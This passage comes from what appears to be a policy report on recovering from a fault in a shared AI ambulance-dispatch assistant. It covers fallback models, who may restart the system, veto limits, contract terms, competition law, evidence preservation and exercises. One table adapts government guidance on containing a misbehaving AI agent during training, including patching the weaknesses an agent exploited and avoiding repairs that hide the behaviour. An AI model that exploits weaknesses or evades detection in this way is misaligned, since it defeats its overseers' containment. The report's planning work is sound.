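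A tabletop exercise would not settle that for the ambulance services. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance to Aid Incident Response and Recovery* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre prefers realistic simulations and recommends rehearsing both shutdown and restart. Matthew Rogers of CISA warned that short, isolated tests can give a false impression of how the whole system would cope. Each control room could work a quiet shift by hand every month, with extra staff standing by, and count the calls each dispatcher handles. Once a year, all three could do this on the same day, so that none could rely on a neighbour that still has the assistant.

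### Another model as the fallback

Switching to another model seems to avoid most of these problems, because dispatchers might keep handling 150 calls an hour. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that organisations should look for alternative models and avoid depending unnecessarily on one provider. When Claude Fable 5 was suspended in June 2026, GitHub and Cosmic could keep using older Claude models. Whether switching works in another incident depends on what the old and new arrangements have in common.

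| What has failed | A's earlier model version | Another developer's model, on H | Another developer's model, on a different host | People with radio and paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's new version misreads an abbreviation | Probably works | Works if it reads the abbreviation correctly | Works if it reads the abbreviation correctly | Works |
| B's instructions contain an error | Fails | Fails | Fails | Works |
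| H's machines are down | Fails | Fails | Works if B's application can run there too | Works if the telephones and maps do not need H |
| A withdraws all its models | Fails | Works | Works | Works |

The backup for NATS's flight planning system did not help in 2023 because it was a copy of the main system. Two language models are not copies of each other, but they may have been trained on much of the same text and could misread the same unusual abbreviation. Both would also receive any error in B's instructions.

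A backup model can be much less useful than it looks if it shares a host with the main model. Suppose each model is unavailable on 1 per cent of days. If their failures are independent, both are unavailable on 0.01 per cent of days, or about once in 27 years. But if a fifth of each model's failures come from the shared host, both are unavailable on about 0.2 per cent of days, or once every 16 months.

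People are slower, but they do not share the model's faults and can ask a caller what she means. A good plan might use the earlier version if the evidence suggests the new one is at fault, another model if A's models are the problem, and people when the members do not know the cause. The substitute needs testing on recorded calls before an incident, because otherwise the services could replace a known fault with an unknown one while handling 150 calls an hour.

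### Who may restart the assistant

Restart authority is the right to return the service to AI operation. One organisation should be able to stop the assistant in the circumstances described earlier, but restarting it should require agreement. A mistaken restart brings back a fault that has already harmed patients, and staff may take days to notice it again. If the assistant is stopped by mistake, the services can see the resulting delays and, for a time, limit them with extra staff. Agreement is also needed because the evidence that a repair has worked is spread among the members.

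If any one member could restart the assistant, the most optimistic would decide for everyone. Suppose that each of the six organisations independently has a 10 per cent chance of believing that a failed repair has worked, and a 90 per cent chance of recognising a successful one:

| Who must agree | Restart after a failed repair | Restart after a successful repair |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the six | 47% | Almost 100% |
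| Three named approvers | 0.1% | 73% |
| All six | 0.0001% | 53% |

Requiring all six to agree would block almost half of the good restarts and give little more protection than requiring three. For each control room, the three could be its duty manager, B's technical lead and a clinician from another service. C1 could then restart while C2 stayed on manual operation. The table is too favourable if all the approvers rely on B's summary of the repair, so the clinician should look at the calls herself. If a regulator has forbidden the assistant, the services also need the regulator's consent.

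### The recovery steps of October 2026 as a checklist

The seventh practice in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is to verify and strengthen containment before resuming an agent's activity. Although the dispatch fault is not a control incident in the agencies' sense, most of the recovery steps, as the National Law Review summarises them, make a useful checklist for it:

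| Recovery step | What it could mean for the assistant | Who confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild from verified copies of the model, code and settings | Install a model version that A has identified and instructions that B has checked | A and B |
| Patch or report the weaknesses that the agent exploited | Correct the handling of the abbreviation and warn A's other customers | A and B |
| Check that monitoring, logs, network limits, permissions and shutdown all work | Turn the assistant off and on in each control room and look for the test in the logs | B, H and the services |
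| Check that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it | Run the late calls through the faulty version and see whether the new alarm goes off | B and the clinician |
| Record the decision and the remaining risk, and prepare a report on the incident | State what nobody has been able to test, and who accepted that | Each service for itself |
| After an incident in training, avoid repairs that reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect | If A retrains the model on the late calls, test it on abbreviations that were not among them | A and the clinician |

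The replay tests only the alarm, so the members also need to test the repair. Retesting the four late calls would not be enough, because A may have corrected exactly those. If the clinician reviews 300 recorded breathing complaints and finds no dangerous ranking, the true rate of dangerous rankings is probably below 1 per cent. As a statistical rule of thumb, when nothing goes wrong in n independent trials, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/n. For investigations, the agencies recommend having people verify key facts and cross-checking with models from outside the original model's family. The same precaution makes sense here, since another of A's models might misread the abbreviation in the same way.

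The agencies want activity to resume only once an organisation's leadership is satisfied with the risk. Here, six organisations each have their own leadership, and only three of those are responsible for patients. The checklist also needs two steps for the control rooms. First, staff must enter the calls they took on paper before the assistant proposes ambulances, or it may propose one that is already on its way to someone. Second, they need a set time for switching back to the assistant, so that no dispatcher assumes it is ranking calls while it is still off.

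### When one member refuses to restart

Requiring agreement gives each approver a veto, which can prolong harm. In the earlier calculation, an hour of manual work did 2 units of harm and an hour with the fault did 10. If the members now think there is a 5 per cent chance that the fault remains, running the assistant would do an average of 0.5 units of harm an hour, so each hour that an approver refuses to restart it adds an average of 1.5 units of harm to patients. If a growing backlog raises the harm from manual work to 5 units an hour, restarting does less harm on average even when the chance of a fault is 40 per cent.

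An approver may also be too cautious because she fears blame. People will blame a duty manager who approves a bad restart, but probably not one who refuses a good one while callers wait. Letting a majority overrule her would be a poor solution, since she may be the only one who has seen the evidence.

A refusal does less harm if the assistant returns in stages. At first the assistant could make proposals that only B and the clinician see, while dispatchers work by hand. It could then return for everything except breathing complaints. If that raises capacity to 130 calls an hour, the backlog shrinks by 10 an hour instead of growing by 30, and callers' waits get shorter even if the members still disagree about breathing complaints. Those would come back last, with a clinician checking every low priority. Anyone who sees the fault again could return the assistant to the previous stage without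 anyone else's agreement. The hidden trial should include C1, because staff at C3 never use the abbreviation and a success there would be almost no evidence that the repair works.

Vetoes can also have a time limit. The clinician's objection might lapse after two hours unless she produces new evidence or names a test that could settle it. This limit should not apply to the duty manager, who could turn the assistant off again at once, or to B, which should not have to run a product it believes is dangerous. Both should still have to give their reasons within two hours, so that the operations lead can arrange more staff or the services can switch to another model.

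The time limit on a veto must leave enough time for the tests. At one minute per call, one clinician needs five hours to review 300 calls, so a two-hour veto would lapse before she finished. Three clinicians could do it in an hour and 40 minutes, if the services can find three who are free.

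## The agreement between the members

The three ambulance services have no contract with developer A or host H, so neither company has to answer when C1 calls. The most direct remedy is a short incident agreement that all six organisations sign and takes priority over their other contracts until the incident ends. If A will not sign, B can write the same terms into its contract with A and give the services the right to enforce them, but this protects the services only while B keeps buying from A.

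### Terms to settle beforehand

The specimen terms here are starting points for a lawyer, and the times in them are invented.

The services need access to B's records and to old model versions. Storing a version is not the same as being able to run it, because A may keep the weights but have no machines ready to serve them. The term should cover both:

> B and H will give the joint body's analyst the records of any call a service names, within two hours. For six months after B replaces a model version, A will keep it and be able to run it again within four hours.

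Contact times add up when organisations call one another in turn. If C1 calls B, B calls H and H calls A, three limits of 30 minutes allow a delay of an hour and a half. One number that rings every duty officer at once avoids this:

> Each member's duty officer will answer the shared incident number within 10 minutes at any hour. Someone who can change that member's part of the system will join the call within 30 minutes.

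A suspension clause should prevent the loss of fees from delaying a decision to stop, but a supplier that is paid indefinitely has little reason to hurry the repair. Fees could therefore continue for a day and then stop:

> A service may turn off the assistant in its own control room at any time without breaching any contract. Fees continue for the first 24 hours of a suspension, whoever ordered it, and then stop until the assistant returns. A member that learns of a legal order affecting the assistant will tell the others at once, unless the order forbids it.

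The last sentence covers suspensions that no member chose. In March 2026 the US government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. A California court struck down one designation in August, but a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other at the end of September. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), government contractors that rely on Anthropic's models now face legal risk and operational disruption, although Anthropic has challenged the ruling. If something similar happened to A, the services would need to know before B switched models.

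Members can share costs more easily if they separate the cost of the response from compensation for the harm. The response may be fairly cheap. Four borrowed dispatchers working eight hours at £40 an hour cost £1,280, so it makes no sense for C2 to wait for them while lawyers discuss who caused the fault. C3 is lending staff to solve a problem it does not have, so it also needs some assurance that it will be repaid.

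Each member pays its own staff. If a service lends staff or ambulances, a common fund repays it within 30 days. A payment from the fund is not evidence of who caused the incident.

The public should get facts about the ambulance service from a single source, so that callers do not have to compare six accounts. But if every member had to approve each statement, the slowest or most nervous member would decide when the public heard anything, much as Irregular's customers determined when it published its own account.

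The operations lead's service will publish an update within an hour of the change to manual work and every two hours after that. Other members have 15 minutes to correct facts but may not block the update. No member will state a cause before the analyst has seen the records. Any member may immediately warn people in danger.

### Competition law

Most members of the dispatch body are not rivals, since A supplies B and B supplies the services. Rivals would meet if B kept another developer's model as a fallback and both developers joined the same call. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Two developers could safely compare how their models read an abbreviation, but agreeing on when each would release its next model would be much riskier. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that authorities or private plaintiffs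 could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or innovation, even if the companies slowed down for safety.

In late 2026 US officials were fairly relaxed about cooperation on safety but sceptical of a special antitrust exemption for it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked in September for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), responded that in his personal opinion everyone "should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulations and an antitrust exemption together. OpenAI's Chris Lehane saw no need for a waiver for the safety talks his company was already holding with Anthropic and Google.

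Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division of the Department of Justice, also thought existing law could accommodate safety work, and offered a meeting to any developer with a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the department is reportedly considering new guidance and already has a business review process, in which a company describes a plan and asks whether the department would challenge it. The two agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity explains that sharing technical information about threats is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if companies design the exchange properly, but it does not settle whether they may coordinate release dates or the pace of development.

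However, there is no general guidance. The agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and began seeking views on a replacement in February 2026. They had not issued one by July, according to aicentral's newsletter commentary *The “Safety” Cartel*. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. The dispatch fault would fit none of these categories. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* relays a Bloomberg report, based on one unnamed person, that lawmakers have added the proposal to the annual defence bill.

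For the six organisations, the simplest remedy is to keep rivals on separate calls, with B or the analyst passing on only the facts each needs. If rivals must meet, the agreement can limit discussion to technical facts about the incident and exclude prices, costs, customers and release plans. Each developer should also decide for itself what to do with its model.

> Members will discuss only what they need to contain the incident and restore the service. Each supplier decides independently whether to change, withdraw or release its products.

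### Confidentiality and legal privilege

A company may withhold a log because a contract forbids disclosure, because the log reveals a trade secret, or because its lawyers fear losing legal privilege. Privilege lets a client keep communications with a lawyer out of court, but sharing them with an outsider can forfeit it. It generally covers the advice but not the underlying facts, so B cannot make the time of a bad proposal privileged by discussing it with its lawyer.

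The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes some of these worries for companies that share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists its main protections. Companies keep legal privilege and trade secret protection for the information they share, and do not face antitrust liability for sharing it. The public cannot obtain the information through freedom of information laws, and federal agencies may use it only for cybersecurity.

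The Act expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it in November until 30 January 2026. After another short lapse, a law that President Trump signed on 3 February restored it retroactively until 30 September, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). The latest extension runs until 11 December 2026. The House has passed a defence bill that would keep the Act in force through 2035, but a Senate vote to start floor debate on the bill failed in July, and debate had still not started by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Senator Rand Paul has also held up a long-term renewal because he wants it to address free speech, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

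Renewal would probably not help the ambulance services much, because the Act, like CISA's playbook, is about attacks and not malfunctions. The members should therefore write protections of their own that apply to both:

> Despite any confidentiality term between them, members may share the facts of an incident with one another: logs, times, settings, versions and test results. They may use these facts only to respond to the incident and prevent another. Each member keeps its legal advice to itself.

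The services would remove patients' names from the records before sharing them, except where the clinician needs the names. The term would not stop a court from ordering any member to disclose the facts.

### Liability and automated actions

An engineer who writes "our update caused this" at three in the morning may help the other members find the fault hours sooner, but she may also have written the most important line in a lawsuit against her employer. The agreement can reduce this risk among the members:

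> Nothing a member says or does on an incident call is an admission of liability to another member. Time limits for claims between members pause for six months after the incident.

Because of the pause, no member has to sue early to protect a claim. The agreement cannot limit the rights of patients, who have not signed it, and it does not bind regulators or prosecutors. In England and Wales, an apology is not in itself an admission of negligence under the Compensation Act 2006, so C1 can apologise to a family without waiting for its lawyers.

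Members may also disagree about whose action it was when the AI system did something by itself. The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), from the United Nations body for international trade law, deals with this question for contracts. It takes effect only in countries that enact it.

Suppose the assistant can book ambulances from a private company, D, when C1's own are busy. C1 normally books two a night, and a fault makes the assistant book 40. Under Article 7, C1 and D first follow any procedure they have agreed for attributing automated actions. If they have none, the bookings are attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, which is C1. C1 cannot disown the bookings by arguing that no human there made them, or that B wrote the software.

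Under Article 8, which covers unexpected actions, D may not rely on the bookings if C1 could not reasonably have expected them and D knew, or should have known, that C1 did not expect them. Forty bookings from a customer that usually makes two should have prompted D to telephone, whereas with five, D could plausibly have thought that C1 was having a busy night.

These articles determine whether C1 is bound by the bookings, but not whether B must repay C1 or whether anyone owes a patient compensation. The members' agreement can likewise attribute each automated action to the organisation that was using the system, and leave the question of fault until the investigation ends. C1 could then deal with D that night without first proving that B or A had made a mistake.

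### Repairing the system and keeping the evidence

A quick repair can destroy the evidence of what went wrong. If B rewrites the assistant's instructions and A replaces the model version on the same afternoon, ambulances may stop arriving late, but nobody will know which change worked. Restarting H's machines can also erase any data held only in memory.

Article 73(6) of the EU AI Act addresses part of this conflict. After reporting a serious incident, the provider of a high-risk system must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. If its investigation would alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, the provider must inform the authorities first, but it does not have to wait for their permission. The rule will bind B but not A or H. Like the Act's other duties for high-risk systems, it will apply to emergency dispatch from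 2 December 2027.

The conflict is much smaller if the members stop the assistant's faulty function before they copy the evidence. In the earlier calculation, the fault did 10 units of harm an hour and manual work did 2. If copying takes 20 minutes, patients suffer about 3.3 units of harm with the function on and about 0.7 with it off. Turning off the function in the application is also safer for the evidence than cutting power to the machines.

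When a member calls an incident, A, B and H will stop automatic deletion of related records. Before changing the model, instructions or settings, a member will save the existing version and note the time. If saving it would endanger patients, the member may make the change first but must record exactly what it changed.

The saved copy should include the contents of any database the assistant consulted. Otherwise B may later run the right model with the right instructions and still get a different answer.

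### The UK regime for critical third parties

UK finance has a legal version of much of this agreement. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) then jointly oversee the services that matter to the sector. The duties in the FCA's *Critical Third Parties Instrument 2024* (2024) translate fairly well to provider B:

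| Duty of a critical third party | Deadline | Equivalent for B |
|---|---|---|
| Write an incident management playbook for recovery, communication and support to client firms | 12 months after designation | Agree a playbook with the three services |
| Exercise the playbook with a representative sample of client firms | 12 months after designation, then at least every two years | Include all three services |
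| Report an incident to the regulators and affected firms | As soon as practicable, with updates after significant changes | Tell all three services at once |
| Explain the root causes, repairs and risk of recurrence | Within a reasonable time after the incident ends | Send the same final report to every member |
| Map the people, technology and suppliers behind the service | 12 months after designation | List A's model version and H's machines |
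| Prepare for the service to end or move to another supplier | Must be in place | Return the services' data in a usable form |

The initial report must include, as far as the supplier knows, the cause, the action taken so far, the expected recovery time and a contact for affected firms. The supplier must also set a maximum tolerable level of disruption and tell its clients what it is. This level differs from the impact tolerance that each financial firm sets for its own service.

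The rules define "disruption" to include a service that fails to perform as intended, so an AI supplier could have to report seriously wrong answers as well as an outage. In finance, the law also already requires important suppliers to cooperate through "collective incident response frameworks", which the rules define as any groups of firms, regulators or both that exist to help them respond together.

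However, the reports go only from the supplier to others. B would not know about the late ambulances until C1 told it, so the dispatch agreement also needs to require the services to tell B and one another. Copying the sampling rule would also be unsuitable for a small group. If B chose two of the three services at random, one time in three it would leave out C1, where staff use the abbreviation most. The trade body UK Finance raised the choice of sample in its comments on the draft rules, and warned that low thresholds for notification could send firms so many alerts that they stopped paying attention.

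The Treasury has designated cloud suppliers as critical third parties, but no stand-alone AI developer. The government's July 2026 announcement, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, names Microsoft Ireland Operations, Google Cloud EMEA, Amazon Web Services EMEA and Oracle Corporation UK as the first four, effective 13 July. Five more followed on 17 November: BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

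In January, Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate critical AI and cloud providers. After the July announcement, it added that specific AI firms might need designation as their use in finance grows, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*. The regime might already affect AI developers indirectly, because a critical third party must take reasonable steps to make its essential suppliers cooperate with its duties. A developer whose model runs on a designated cloud could be such a supplier if a systemic service depended on that model.

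Nobody can yet judge how well the regime works in an incident. The four cloud companies have until July 2027 to write their playbooks and hold their first exercises with client firms.

### What exercises have found

CISA has held two tabletop exercises on AI incidents. For the first, in June 2024, more than 50 AI experts from government and industry met at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. SecurityWeek reported that they spent four hours on a simulated cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system. They looked for information they could share and tested how companies and public agencies would work together. The second exercise brought in AI companies and infrastructure operators that were adopting AI, and tested a draft of CISA's playbook.

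CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes what the exercises were meant to examine, including companies' response procedures in a multistage incident, but does not report how well the participants did. The exercises are therefore better evidence that the playbook received some testing than that it would work.

Cyber Storm IX, a much larger exercise in April 2024, tested the relationship between cloud hosts and their customers, though it was not about AI. More than 2,200 people from over 200 organisations took part over three days. In the scenario, attackers exploited badly configured cloud accounts, with food and agriculture as the main target. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024) reports that many customers were surprised by how little their cloud provider could see of their data and workloads during an incident. It also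 notes that some providers were criticised for supplying basic security logs only to customers who bought a premium package. C1's managers could easily overestimate what H can see, and B might discover too late that it had not paid for the logs everyone wanted.

Three other findings bear on the agreement. Organisations had trouble linking their technical response to their business response. The dispatch body would have the same trouble if B's engineers repaired the assistant without talking to the operations lead. Participants had a limited understanding of the federal arrangements for coordinating a major incident, although these had existed on paper for years. Established relationships were key to coordination, so the people on the contact list should meet before they need one another.

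Financial firms have also rehearsed the failure of a shared supplier. The scenario in Protiviti's *SIFMA's Quantum Dawn VII After Action Report* is a data disruption at a fictional cloud-hosted company that firms worldwide use to trade US government debt. The ambulance services could likewise run an exercise in which the fault is at the supplier, where none of them can repair it.

An exercise can prove that something is broken, but a successful exercise is weaker evidence that it works. If B's duty engineer cannot get C1's logs in an exercise, she will not get them during an incident either. But if B's duty telephone fails one night in five, there is still a 41 per cent chance that all four quarterly tests will succeed. Participants also know that no patient is waiting and that no court will read their messages. CISA described Cyber Storm IX as a "no-fault learning environment", which helps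 people learn but removes the fear of blame that keeps companies quiet in a real incident.

Exercises usually begin after someone has announced an incident. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had recorded the breach about four weeks before it told the Australian agency, so an exercise that opened with the telephone call would have skipped the longest delay. The dispatch body could test the earlier stage by mixing ten wrongly ranked practice calls into C1's routine training, without warning C1's duty managers or B, and measuring how long someone takes to ring the incident number.
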